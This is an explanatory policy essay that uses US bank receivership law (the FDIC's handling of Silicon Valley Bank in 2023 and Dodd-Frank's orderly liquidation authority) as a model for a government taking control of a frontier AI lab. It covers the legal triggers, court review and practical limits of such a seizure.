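# Bank Receivership Powers as a Model for Taking Control of a Frontier AI Lab

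## Receivership, conservatorship and why they are discussed for AI labs

Bank receivership is a legal procedure in which a public authority takes control of a failed bank, removes its managers and sells or winds up its business. In the United States that authority is nearly always the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures bank deposits. It can take over a bank on a Friday and have it open under new management on Monday. Lawyers use the term "resolution" for handling a failed financial institution under a special law instead of ordinary bankruptcy.

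Since 2024, people who work on AI policy have argued about whether a government will take control of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Few published proposals apply receivership directly to such companies, but the comparison is useful because the debate about "nationalizing AI" often conflates very different kinds of state control, which American bank lawyers have learned to distinguish over more than 160 years.

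### Why banks have their own failure regime

A bank takes in money that depositors can withdraw on any day and lends it out for years. This mismatch is useful because households want ready cash and home buyers need years to repay their loans. It also makes all banks fragile, even well-run ones. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in a 1983 model, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes in plain terms.

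Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with a dollar each, keeps 10 dollars in cash and has lent out the other 90. If nobody panics, borrowers repay the loans and the bank can pay everyone. If it must sell its loans this week, buyers offer perhaps 70 cents on the dollar, so it has only 73 dollars to pay out, including its cash. The first 73 people in the queue get their money and the last 27 get nothing. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound should therefore still rush to withdraw if she expects the others to, and a false rumour can cause a run as easily as a true one.

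Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. The FDIC guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more if the money is spread across several categories of account. But the guarantee also gives the public a stake in how a bank fails, because the insurer has to pay more if a hopeless bank stays open and keeps losing money.

Ordinary bankruptcy is poorly suited to a failing bank. In a large case under Chapter 11, the reorganization procedure for companies, a judge supervises, the old managers usually stay in charge, and for the first 120 days only they may propose a plan. A "stay" stops creditors from collecting their debts in the meantime. Bliss and Kaufman (2006) compare the two systems in *A comparison of U.S. corporate and bank insolvency resolution*, and bank law is the opposite on almost every point: a regulator starts the process, the FDIC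 runs it, senior managers leave, and courts are involved mainly afterwards. A freeze on claims gives an airline time to reorganize, but at a bank it would cut depositors off from money they need for next week's rent and wages, so the freeze itself would cause much of the harm.

The National Bank Act of 1864 allowed the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, to appoint a receiver "forthwith", without going to court. Banks at the time issued notes that circulated as currency, and the government wanted a failed bank's notes to keep their value, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *The History and Rationale for a Separate Bank Resolution Process* (2012). When Congress passed a lasting bankruptcy law in 1898, it left banks out. Deposits have since replaced notes, but they are also claims on banks that people use to pay their bills.

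A receiver has reason to keep a failed bank's business alive as well as pay its depositors. The number of American banks halved in three years during the Great Depression, and the economist Ben Bernanke found that the economy lost the banks' knowledge of their borrowers, which other lenders could not quickly replace. In 1987 Congress gave the FDIC the power to keep a failed bank's business going through a bridge bank, a temporary bank that runs it until the FDIC sells or closes the bridge bank. The Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), the international standard, reflects the same concern. Under that standard, an authority should be able to step in before a firm's debts exceed its assets, replace the directors, override the shareholders and keep vital services running without exposing taxpayers to loss.

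### Who manages, who owns and when it ends

A receiver sells, transfers or winds up a failed firm's business, while a conservator keeps the firm running, in principle until it recovers. Carpenter and Contino's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (2023) explains that in either role the FDIC acquires every power the bank's shareholders, directors and officers held, and that regulators can appoint it without notice or a hearing. Only two banks went through conservatorship between 1934 and 2005. No judge supervises either process while it is under way, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutory Bankruptcy Alternatives* (2023) describes as perhaps the greatest procedural difference from bankruptcy.

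Governments also intervene in companies while leaving their managers in place, and commentators often call these interventions "takeovers" too. The table separates the different kinds of intervention.

| Measure | Who manages | Who owns | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivership | The receiver | Shareholders lose control and keep only a claim on what is left after the creditors | When the receiver has disposed of the assets and dealt with the claims |
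| Conservatorship | The conservator | Shareholders, but without their voting power | When the firm recovers or goes into receivership |
| Stop order (a legal order to suspend a model's development, release or use) | The existing managers | The existing shareholders | When the authority lifts it or a court strikes it down |
| Bailout | Usually the existing managers, under conditions | The existing shareholders, sometimes alongside the state | When the firm repays or the state sells out |
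| Minority state shareholding | The existing managers | Private shareholders and the state | When the state sells |
| Nationalization | People whom the state appoints | The state | No built-in date |

A stop order leaves a model under its developer's control and works only as long as the developer complies. A small shareholding gives the state even less control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and notes that the government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. He favours keeping such holdings passive, with voting rights capped or suspended, because a state that profits from an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. A stake on those terms would bring the public some money but would not let the state decide whether a model goes on sale.

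Conservatorship and nationalization look much alike at first, since in both cases outsiders run the company and shareholders are powerless. The difference is that a conservatorship is supposed to end. If it never does, the state has come close to nationalizing the company without buying it. The rule for ending control therefore deserves as much attention as the trigger, the condition that the law requires before the state may step in.

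Regulators may appoint the FDIC when a bank cannot meet its obligations, but they may also do so when it is in an unsafe or unsound condition, conceals its books, refuses an inspection, or wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order, or when its board consents. The term "failed bank" can therefore mislead. Congress added unsafe operation to the grounds for national banks in 1876. Anyone who wants to apply the bank model to AI will have to rely on the grounds other than inability to pay, since a lab that builds something dangerous may be very profitable.

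### How the question reached AI

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) approached, the US government would organize a project like the Manhattan Project and bring the private labs into it.

Others in the field found this too simple. They argued that the industry already had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of people, and that several labs were part of some of the largest companies in the world. The government, they said, could get what it wanted with much less trouble by gradually increasing its control through reporting duties, licences and board seats. They called this "soft nationalization". They also listed state appointment of a lab's directors and executives as a possible step, citing as precedent the 2008 takeover of the mortgage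 companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which was a conservatorship.

The argument reached a wider public in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military uses of the company's models. Futurism reported that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, told a technology summit that an industry that took white-collar jobs and rejected the military would bring nationalization on itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had long thought it might be better if a government built artificial general intelligence, though he did not think that outcome very likely on the current path. The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

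The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the word "nationalize" obscures the practical issues of who has custody of a model, who decides on its release and who can overrule the company. The essay predicts that the US government will escalate in stages. First it will gain visibility through tests and incident reports, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw the labs into classified and military work. The essay expects outright seizure to become a serious option only if those stages disappoint or after a crisis.

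This forecast is persuasive for ordinary times, and much of its first stage has already happened, but it offers little guidance for a crisis. If a takeover did come, somebody would need to know which law authorized it, who would run the company, and when outside control would end. Receivership appeals to people who worry about that situation because it offers full control, a stated trigger and, at least in theory, a way to end the takeover.

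### What there is to take over

A frontier lab has five main parts, and control of one does not bring control of the rest.

A model is made up of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A custodian (the public body or appointed person who holds control after a takeover) could secure the company's copy and still not know whether another exists.

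Running the weights takes chips and data centres, and a lab may rent much of this hardware from a cloud company. Whoever took over the lab would then control the rental contract but not the rented data centres themselves. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, and points to reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way round the safeguards on an Anthropic model. An order to the cloud company might well shut a model down faster than seizing the lab, but it would not let anyone repair the model or run it safely.

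To do that, the custodian needs the lab's staff, who know how the training system works and which safeguards are weak, but who can resign. Even the Chinese government, which has far more leverage over private firms than the US government does, faces this limit. According to The Cairo Review, a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind however much computing power the state gave it.

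Some of a lab's contracts with customers, suppliers and lenders may let the other party terminate when control changes. Under the FSB's resolution standard, a takeover should not by itself count as a default while the firm keeps performing its obligations, and the authority can briefly suspend early termination rights, for instance for up to two business days. A custodian without such a statute would have to persuade each counterparty to stay.

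The last part is the governing board, which appoints the executives and makes decisions that bind the company. The directors may be elected by holders of control shares, which carry voting power but little or no claim on profits. Receivership works best for replacing a board, but the new board would still be directing engineers who might leave and relying on machines that someone else might own.

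Banks are easier to take over in this respect because most of what they own consists of loans and other legal claims, which a statute can move from one holder to another overnight. Bernanke's finding about lost knowledge of borrowers shows that even a bank's business includes more than its legal claims. Much more of a frontier lab's business lies outside such claims.

### Three emergencies

The case for a takeover power depends on the kind of disaster it is meant to address, and a law written for one kind would work badly for others.

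Financial collapse is the scenario closest to bank law. Kalash notes that many leading AI companies are valued on hopes of future dominance, while their current economics are uncertain and they need a lot of capital. If one ran out of money, its customers, including public agencies, could lose a service they depend on, and its model weights might go to the highest bidder. But AI labs don't hold deposits, so the strongest reason for keeping bank failures out of the bankruptcy courts doesn't apply to them. Kalash proposes that the state negotiate in advance for critical public services to continue and for a third party to hold safety documents and essential model infrastructure in escrow in case the company fails, without promising a rescue. For an insolvency with no wider danger, this looks more proportionate than a seizure power.

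The second emergency is a dangerous model that the company cannot or will not contain. The company may be solvent, so a trigger based only on its balance sheet would not be met. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example by finding unknown software vulnerabilities or making biological engineering much easier. The others are a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A company that has lost control of its model may welcome help, much as a bank's board can consent to receivership, and the difficulty is finding a custodian who would do better. A company that refuses to act would presumably face a stop order first, and a takeover only if it disobeyed. In both cases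 the custodian's most important task may be to switch something off, whereas a bank receiver tries to keep essential services running.

In the third case, insiders use the technology to seize power. A few executives, or engineers with access to the weights, might secretly use the company's most capable systems for cyberattacks, surveillance or political manipulation on their own behalf. Insider abuse is a loosely similar problem in banking, and Carpenter and Contino mention it as one reason scholars have given for keeping failed banks out of ordinary bankruptcy. Surprise matters far more here than in the other two cases, because a warning would give the conspirators time to copy the weights or destroy evidence. The evidence would also be thin, and a power to act on thin evidence without notice is easy to abuse. If the conspirators had allies in the government, those allies could use a takeover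 statute to give them control of the lab.

Whichever emergency a legislature plans for, it faces the same three questions. The first is whether the custodian would really control the weights, the machines and enough of the staff, and soon enough to matter. The second is whether the power is legitimate, which depends on a law that sets the trigger in advance and gives the owners a fair chance to contest the seizure and claim compensation. The third is who restrains the custodian. American bank law provides very little restraint. Congress freed the FDIC, when it acts as conservator or receiver, from direction by any other federal or state agency, and barred the courts, with limited exceptions, from restraining its work. That may be tolerable when the FDIC holds a book of mortgages, but the custodian of a frontier model could use the model against other people.

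## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: how the FDIC takes over a bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the cash of much of California's technology industry. At the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets and $175.4 billion in deposits (Wang, 2023). About 90% of the deposits were uninsured, because many customers were start-ups that kept far more than the $250,000 insurance limit in a single account. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and its branches opened under a new owner on Monday 27 March. In those seventeen days the FDIC used most of the powers Congress has given it over failed banks.

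### The run

On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling Treasury bonds and mortgage securities, and its parent company said it was raising new capital. The bank's president also told investors that clients were spending their cash quickly and that deposits were below forecast, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly. On Thursday, start-ups and venture capital firms urged one another over social media and private networks to withdraw their money. Within eight hours, customers had asked for about $42 billion, nearly a quarter of all deposits, according to California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI 2023).

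By the close of business the bank's cash balance was minus $958 million. Regulators had helped it try to move collateral that it could borrow against, but it still could not cover its "cash letter", the batch of cheques and other payments that the Federal Reserve presents to a bank for settlement. Fortune (2023) wrote that the bank had run out of cash and of ways to get it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later told Congress that another $100 billion was due to leave on the Friday. The two days' requests totalled about 85 per cent of deposits, far more than any bank keeps in cash.

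### Friday: closure and appointment

Regulators usually close a failing bank on a Friday evening, which gives the FDIC a weekend to work, but SVB could not last the day. Clothilde Hewlett, the state commissioner, signed DFPI's two-page *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023). She found that the bank could not be expected to pay its obligations as they came due, that it was insolvent and that its financial condition made its business unsafe. The state's Financial Code required only one of these findings. She also wrote that the bank had been in sound financial condition until the day before, which is hard to reconcile with what federal reviewers concluded seven weeks later.

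Federal law (12 U.S.C. 1821) lists thirteen grounds for appointing a receiver. One is that a bank will probably be unable to meet its depositors' demands, which was SVB's situation. Others cover a bank that wastes its assets through unlawful or unsafe practices, loses its deposit insurance or is convicted of money laundering. California acted under its own law and then offered the receivership to the FDIC, which may refuse such an offer from a state. If California had hesitated, the FDIC's board could have appointed the FDIC itself, after consulting the other regulators, to limit a loss to the insurance fund, so one lenient regulator can't keep a troubled bank open.

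When the FDIC was appointed receiver, it automatically took over the powers of SVB's owners and managers under the law, without a shareholder vote or court order. The directors also had little reason to fight the takeover, because the U.S. Code protects directors who consent to a receivership in good faith from suits by shareholders and creditors. The FDIC can still sue them for gross negligence in running the bank.

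The FDIC first created the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, a temporary bank with no capital and no board, mainly to give insured depositors their money. The OCC (2023), the federal office that charters national banks, approved it by letter and let it open as soon as the letter arrived. The FDIC (2023) promised insured depositors full access to their money by Monday morning. Uninsured depositors would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. The certificate's value would depend on how much Silicon Valley Bank's assets sold for. Many companies therefore did not know how they would pay their staff.

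### The weekend: who bears the loss

That treatment of uninsured depositors followed from the least-cost test in section 1823 of the U.S. Code. The FDIC must meet its obligations to insured depositors by the method that costs the insurance fund least. It must compare the alternatives at present value, write down its assumptions about interest rates and asset recoveries, and keep the record for at least five years. It may not protect uninsured depositors or other creditors if doing so would increase the fund's loss. A buyer may still take on the uninsured deposits if the fund loses no more on them than it would in a liquidation. The FDIC looked for a buyer over the weekend but received no bid it could accept.

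The only other way to protect everyone was the systemic-risk exception. It requires written recommendations from two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then determine that following the least-cost test would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce that harm. Congress must receive written notice within three days, and the Government Accountability Office reviews the decision. The FDIC recovers the extra loss through a special charge on the banking industry.

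Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception on Sunday 12 March, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank the same day, so the fear that the run would spread had a concrete basis. The exception covered SVB's depositors but not its shareholders.

The votes are a check on spending, and the seizure itself requires no similar votes. One state commissioner could take the bank from its owners, but giving its customers more than the minimum required the approval of two federal boards and a cabinet member. Congress seems to have worried more about bailouts than about wrongful takeovers. That is a reasonable priority for banks, but a law that copied the model for another industry would put its strictest safeguards on spending rather than on the decision to take control.

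### Monday: the bridge bank

With the exception in place, the FDIC moved all deposits and nearly all assets into a bridge bank, which opened on Monday 13 March with normal hours and online banking, according to S&P Global (2023). The FDIC chose Tim Mayopoulos, former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, as the bridge bank's chief executive.

The FDIC could do this in a weekend because it can transfer a failed bank's assets and liabilities "without any approval, assignment, or consent". In an ordinary sale, lawyers would spend months collecting signatures from landlords, borrowers and software suppliers. A transfer to an existing bank still requires approval from that bank's federal regulator, but a transfer to a bridge bank needs no further approval.

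Congress gave the FDIC close control over the bridge bank. The FDIC appoints the bank's five to ten directors, can remove them, sets their pay and that of senior managers, and must approve the choice of chief executive. The bridge bank needs no capital. Legally it is not a federal agency, and working there does not make its staff federal employees. Unlike a conservatorship, a bridge bank has a deadline. Its status expires after two years, though the FDIC may grant up to three one-year extensions. If the FDIC has found no buyer by then, it must dissolve the bank.

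None of these powers requires employees to stay. Reuters reported that the FDIC offered SVB's staff 45 days of employment at one and a half times their pay.

### Contracts the receiver can leave and others cannot

A bank cannot keep operating if its suppliers cancel their contracts, so Section 1821 makes clauses that end a contract on insolvency or receivership unenforceable against the FDIC. For 90 days after a receiver's appointment, or 45 days after a conservator's, nobody may end a contract with the bank, declare a default or seize the bank's property without the FDIC's consent. In a March notice, the FDIC (2023) reminded vendors that they had to keep performing any contract it had moved to a bridge bank. The bridge bank had to keep paying them.

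The FDIC itself may repudiate any contract or lease that it considers burdensome if doing so would help wind up the bank's affairs in an orderly way. It has a "reasonable period" to decide. The other side can claim its direct losses, but not lost profits or punitive damages. A landlord gets any arrears and the rent up to the date of repudiation, but cannot enforce a clause that makes the rest of the lease fall due at once.

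Financial contracts such as swaps and repurchase agreements (short-term loans in the form of a sale and buy-back of securities) have their own rule, because a trader who cannot close out a position may suffer large losses within days. Counterparties to these contracts have to wait only until 5 p.m. on the next business day before terminating. If the FDIC has told them by then that it has transferred their contracts to a sound institution, they can no longer use the receivership as grounds to terminate. The FDIC must transfer all of the bank's contracts with a given counterparty or none, so it cannot pick out the profitable trades. The 90-day bar does not apply to directors' liability insurance.

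### The sale and the bill

On Sunday 26 March the FDIC announced a sale to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank. First Citizens took on all the remaining deposits, about $119 billion, and bought about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion. The FDIC kept about $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later and agreed to share losses on the commercial loans.

The FDIC estimated at the time that the failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. In November 2023 it approved a special charge on larger banks to recover $16.3 billion, its estimate then of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature together. These estimates change as the FDIC sells the assets it kept, and it won't know the final cost until the receivership closes.

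The bank's parent, SVB Financial Group, was not a bank, so the FDIC's receivership did not cover it. The parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy on 17 March. Congress created a separate power, the orderly liquidation authority, for parent companies and other financial firms that are not banks.

### Seizure first, hearing afterwards

SVB's owners had no hearing before they lost control. American courts normally expect the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes property, but they have long made an exception for banks. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1947 decision in *Fahey v. Mallonee*.

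In 1946 federal officials appointed a conservator for the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without first holding a hearing. Shareholders sued, and a lower court held that Congress had given the regulator a power without proper standards to guide it. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that banking was one of the oldest and most closely supervised trades, so regulators and bankers knew what counted as mismanagement. He conceded that seizing a bank before a hearing was drastic, but reasoned that banks depend on credit, which would not survive a public investigation. He said this was why supervisors had almost always acted this way. The Court held that the hearing the regulations provided after the seizure was sufficient.

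Jackson also argued that the association existed only because it had taken a federal charter, under a statute that included the power to appoint a conservator. It therefore could not keep the benefits of that statute while rejecting one of its main conditions.

I find it useful to separate these arguments, since they do not travel equally well.

The credit argument depends on runs, and it covers only businesses that a public investigation would destroy. The charter argument depends on a licence that the firm accepted in advance, and no frontier lab holds one. Even for banks, the charter argument is the weaker of the two, because nobody can run a bank without a charter, so accepting one is not much of a choice.

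Court review after the seizure is also narrow. Section 1821 gives a bank 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the FDIC, and the court must either dismiss the case or order the removal. A bank has this right only if the FDIC appointed itself, or if a federal regulator appointed it over a state bank that is short of capital. California appointed the FDIC at SVB, so SVB would have had to contest the seizure under state law.

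Courts may not interfere with a receiver's work, so a judge could not have delayed the sale to First Citizens while a lawsuit went ahead. The sale came sixteen days after the seizure, well within the 30 days Congress allows for a challenge where the federal right applies. An owner could therefore file on time and win, but get back a company whose business had already been sold.

Creditors are left with a claim for money. They have at least 90 days from the first published notice to file with the FDIC, which then has 180 days to decide. If the FDIC rejects a claim, the creditor has 60 days to sue or ask for an administrative review. A creditor whose claim succeeds is entitled to no more than it would have received if the bank had simply been liquidated, and shareholders usually get nothing.

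### The capital trigger, and why it did not fire

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open, and the losses grew. Congress wanted regulators to act before a run, so in 1991 it enacted "prompt corrective action", now section 1831o of the U.S. Code. It ties what regulators must do to how much capital a bank has left, which is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts.

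| Category | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | Significantly above every required minimum | None |
| Adequately capitalized | Meets every minimum | No payment to shareholders that would take the bank below a minimum |
| Undercapitalized | Below any minimum | A restoration plan, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Far below any minimum | The regulator must act, for instance by forcing a share sale, ordering a new board election or dismissing executives |
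| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 per cent of total assets or less | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree on something better |

The main advantage of this scheme is that banks can anticipate sanctions and regulators have little room to ignore a bank's problems. By the time a receiver takes over, the owners have normally had months of warning and a chance to put in more money.

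SVB stayed in the top capital category, "well capitalized," right up to the run, because accounting rules let a bank value bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity. Interest rates had risen sharply, and at the end of 2022 these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than SVB's books showed, which was nearly all of its equity. Because the capital categories didn't reflect this loss, California had to rely on the bank's inability to pay as grounds for closing it. By then there was no time for a restoration plan or an orderly search for a buyer.

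The review that Barr led for the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's board and managers first, but also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. By Barr's count, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023) quotes him as saying that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". KQED noted that the review also blamed 2019 rule changes that spared all but the largest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision.

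The Federal Reserve staff who reviewed the failure warned in their preface that they wrote with hindsight and in under seven weeks. They also conceded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, although they thought these would have made the bank more resilient (RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, disputed the emphasis on deregulation and pointed to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises.

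The critics have a point about deregulation, since Barr was judging changes that his predecessor had overseen. The admission that supervisors were slow is more credible, because the Federal Reserve was criticizing itself. The rise in interest rates doesn't excuse the supervisors, since bank examiners routinely check for interest-rate risk and had the authority to demand changes long before March 2023.

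### What the FDIC had before it arrived

Taking over a bank in a weekend requires years of preparation. SVB had a state charter and federal deposit insurance, and both came with the possibility of receivership. Regulators therefore didn't have to invent a power during the crisis or argue about whether it applied to the bank.

The FDIC also knew what kind of business it was taking over, because regulators had supervised the bank before it failed. California's examiners had worked alongside those of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, as Hewlett (2023) told the Senate, and federal regulators must give their supervisory records to the receiver. This early supervision did not prevent the collapse. The measurable trigger was the weakest part of the system in this case, so officials had to rely on the grounds based on inability to pay and unsafe conduct.

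Money mattered as much as information, because the FDIC could immediately guarantee deposits and fund the bridge bank from an insurance fund that banks pay for, without waiting for Congress to vote. It also had experienced staff, having handled nearly 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013. A new agency with the same legal powers but no such staff would have handled the weekend much worse.

Finally, the FDIC had potential buyers, because thousands of American banks know how to run deposit accounts and business loans, and any with enough capital could in principle take over a failed bank. Even so, the first attempt to sell SVB failed, and the FDIC had to offer a steep discount and share future losses to complete the second.

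## Dodd-Frank's orderly liquidation authority: a takeover power for firms that are not banks

The FDIC could take over Silicon Valley Bank in a morning because SVB was an insured bank. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with about $639 billion in assets, was not an insured bank, but it was just as vulnerable to a run. It borrowed much of its money overnight or for a few days at a time, and in September 2008 its lenders stopped renewing the loans. Officials spent the weekend of 13 and 14 September looking for a buyer. They had no fallback because no authority could place Lehman's parent company in receivership, replace its managers or move its business into a bridge company. Lehman filed for ordinary bankruptcy on Monday 15 September.

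Bankruptcy did little to contain the damage. The stay that holds back most creditors does not cover swaps and repurchase agreements, so many of Lehman's trading partners cancelled their contracts within days. On Tuesday a large money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. Economists still argue about whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully have lent Lehman enough to survive, but no official had the power to seize it. More broadly, the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* reports that no regulator at the time could close gaps in regulation that it believed put the whole system at risk.

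Congress responded in July 2010 with Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act (12 U.S.C. 5381 to 5394), which created the orderly liquidation authority (OLA). Bankruptcy is still the normal procedure for a failing financial company, and Title II is for the rare firm whose bankruptcy would seriously harm others.

### Two votes and seven findings

The process starts with a written recommendation to the Treasury Secretary, which must be approved by two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board. The boards can consider making one on their own initiative or at the Secretary's request. They must explain, among other things, why bankruptcy would not be appropriate and how likely a private rescue is.

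Who votes depends on the type of firm. For a securities broker, or a group whose largest US subsidiary is one, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC's board, so it would probably have voted on Lehman. For an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve, and the insurance company itself still goes through liquidation or rehabilitation under state law. Congress evidently wanted someone who knew the firm's business to agree before the government took over the firm.

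The Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President, and must make all seven findings listed in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section. If the company objects, a court will review only two of them.

| Finding | Does the court review it? |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of default | Yes |
| Its failure, handled under ordinary law, would seriously harm US financial stability | No |
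| No viable private alternative can prevent the default | No |
| The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the effect on financial stability | No |
| A receivership would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost to the Treasury and the risk-taking it might encourage | No |
| A federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that the order covers | No |
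| The company meets the Act's definition of a "financial company" | Yes |

A company is in "default or in danger of default" if a bankruptcy case has begun or probably soon will. It also qualifies if any of three things is true or probably will be: losses have used up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this; its debts exceed its assets; or it cannot pay its bills in the normal course of business. Because probable failure is enough, officials can act before the money runs out, which they failed to do at SVB. But all four conditions are financial, so reckless conduct alone, which can justify closing a bank, does not qualify.

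### Twenty-four hours in court

Once the Secretary has made the findings, the company's directors can accept the receivership or fight it. If they accept, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver without going to court. Directors who consent in good faith have the same protection from lawsuits as a bank's directors, but the company gives up its right to appeal.

If the directors refuse, the Secretary must petition the federal District Court in Washington under section 5382 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary files under seal, the company gets notice, and the judge hears its objections in secret. Anyone who recklessly discloses the petition risks a $250,000 fine or five years in prison, or both. The secrecy, like the closure of banks without warning, is meant to prevent a run.

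The judge asks whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company was a financial company and was in or near default. Under this lenient standard, a court generally checks whether an official considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and it can uphold a decision it would not have made itself. The judge does not consider whether the company's failure would endanger the financial system, though that danger is the justification for using Title II instead of bankruptcy.

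The court has 24 hours to rule after receiving the petition. If it has not ruled by then, the law treats the petition as granted and the FDIC can start work, even if the judge needs more time to understand the company's finances. If the court rules for the company in time, it must give the Secretary written reasons, and the Secretary may immediately amend and refile the petition.

The company has 30 days to appeal. The appeals court, and the Supreme Court if it takes the case, may consider only the same two findings, and no court may suspend the receivership during the appeal. A judge also cannot restrain the receiver's work afterwards, except where Title II allows it. By the time an owner wins on appeal, the FDIC may already have sold the business, as it might have for an SVB shareholder who sued in time.

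Even so, Title II gives owners more protection before a takeover than bank law does. A single state commissioner was enough to seize SVB. Seizing a firm like Lehman would first involve two agencies, a cabinet member and, if the directors resist, a judge. The difference makes sense, since such a firm never accepted a bank charter with receivership as one of its conditions. The judge's review is the weakest of these protections because the court still has only 24 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Review*, a summary of section 5382 updated in September 2026.

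### A constitutional challenge that came too early

In 2012 a small Texas bank, the State National Bank of Big Spring, sued the government over several parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. Two advocacy groups, the 60 Plus Association and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, sued with it, and eleven states joined the case. The states led the challenge to Title II. As investors of pension money in financial companies' debt, they objected that the FDIC could pay one creditor more than another with an identical claim, which bankruptcy law would not normally allow. They also argued that the Act gave the executive too much power with too little court review.

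Judge Ellen Huvelle (2013) dismissed *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al* without deciding whether Title II was constitutional. On appeal, Kavanaugh's (2015) opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *State Natl Bank of Big Spring v. Jacob Lew* let the bank continue its separate case against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but upheld the dismissal of the Title II claim. The court found that the states challenging Title II lacked standing (they had not shown an injury that a court could remedy) and that their claim was not ripe, according to Justia's *State Nat'l Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015). The government had not put any company into receivership under the Act, and nobody knew whether it ever would. The law firm Holland & Knight (2015) pointed out that the states could sue again if a liquidation harmed them.

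The ruling is sound under ordinary procedure, but it leaves Title II's constitutionality undecided by any court. The first company with a clear right to challenge it would be one that the Secretary was already trying to seize. Its lawyers would have to raise the question in a sealed hearing, with less than a day to argue it, before a judge whose task is to review two findings about the company's finances.

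### What the receiver must do

The FDIC gets much the same powers over the company as it has over a failed bank, but Title II gives it less choice about the outcome. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions*, the FDIC must determine that it is acting to protect financial stability and not to preserve the company. It must remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure. It may not take shares in the company, which keeps the receivership from becoming state ownership. The FDIC can also recover up to two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible, and it can go back further in cases of fraud.

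The receiver pays shareholders last. It first covers its own expenses, then money owed to the government, then staff wages and benefits up to a cap, then ordinary creditors, then creditors who agreed to rank below them, and then unpaid salaries of senior executives.

Each creditor must receive at least what it would have got if the company had instead gone through Chapter 7, the bankruptcy procedure for selling a company's assets and closing it. Above that minimum, the FDIC may treat similar creditors differently if this keeps essential operations going or raises the value of what is left. Suppose Chapter 7 would have paid 40 cents on the dollar. The FDIC could pay a computer supplier in full to keep the trading systems running and give a bondholder with the same legal rank only 40 cents. The minimum is uncertain because the Chapter 7 sale never happens and somebody has to estimate its proceeds.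 It would also be low during a panic, when a forced sale of a giant firm would raise very little.

The FDIC pays for a liquidation through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, an account at the Treasury. The fund holds no reserve, so the FDIC borrows from the Treasury after a failure. For the first 30 days it may borrow up to 10 per cent of the company's total assets. After that, or sooner if it has finished valuing the company, it may borrow up to 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, but only once it has agreed a repayment plan with the Treasury. For a company with $1 trillion of assets, the limit would be $100 billion at first and perhaps several hundred billion later.

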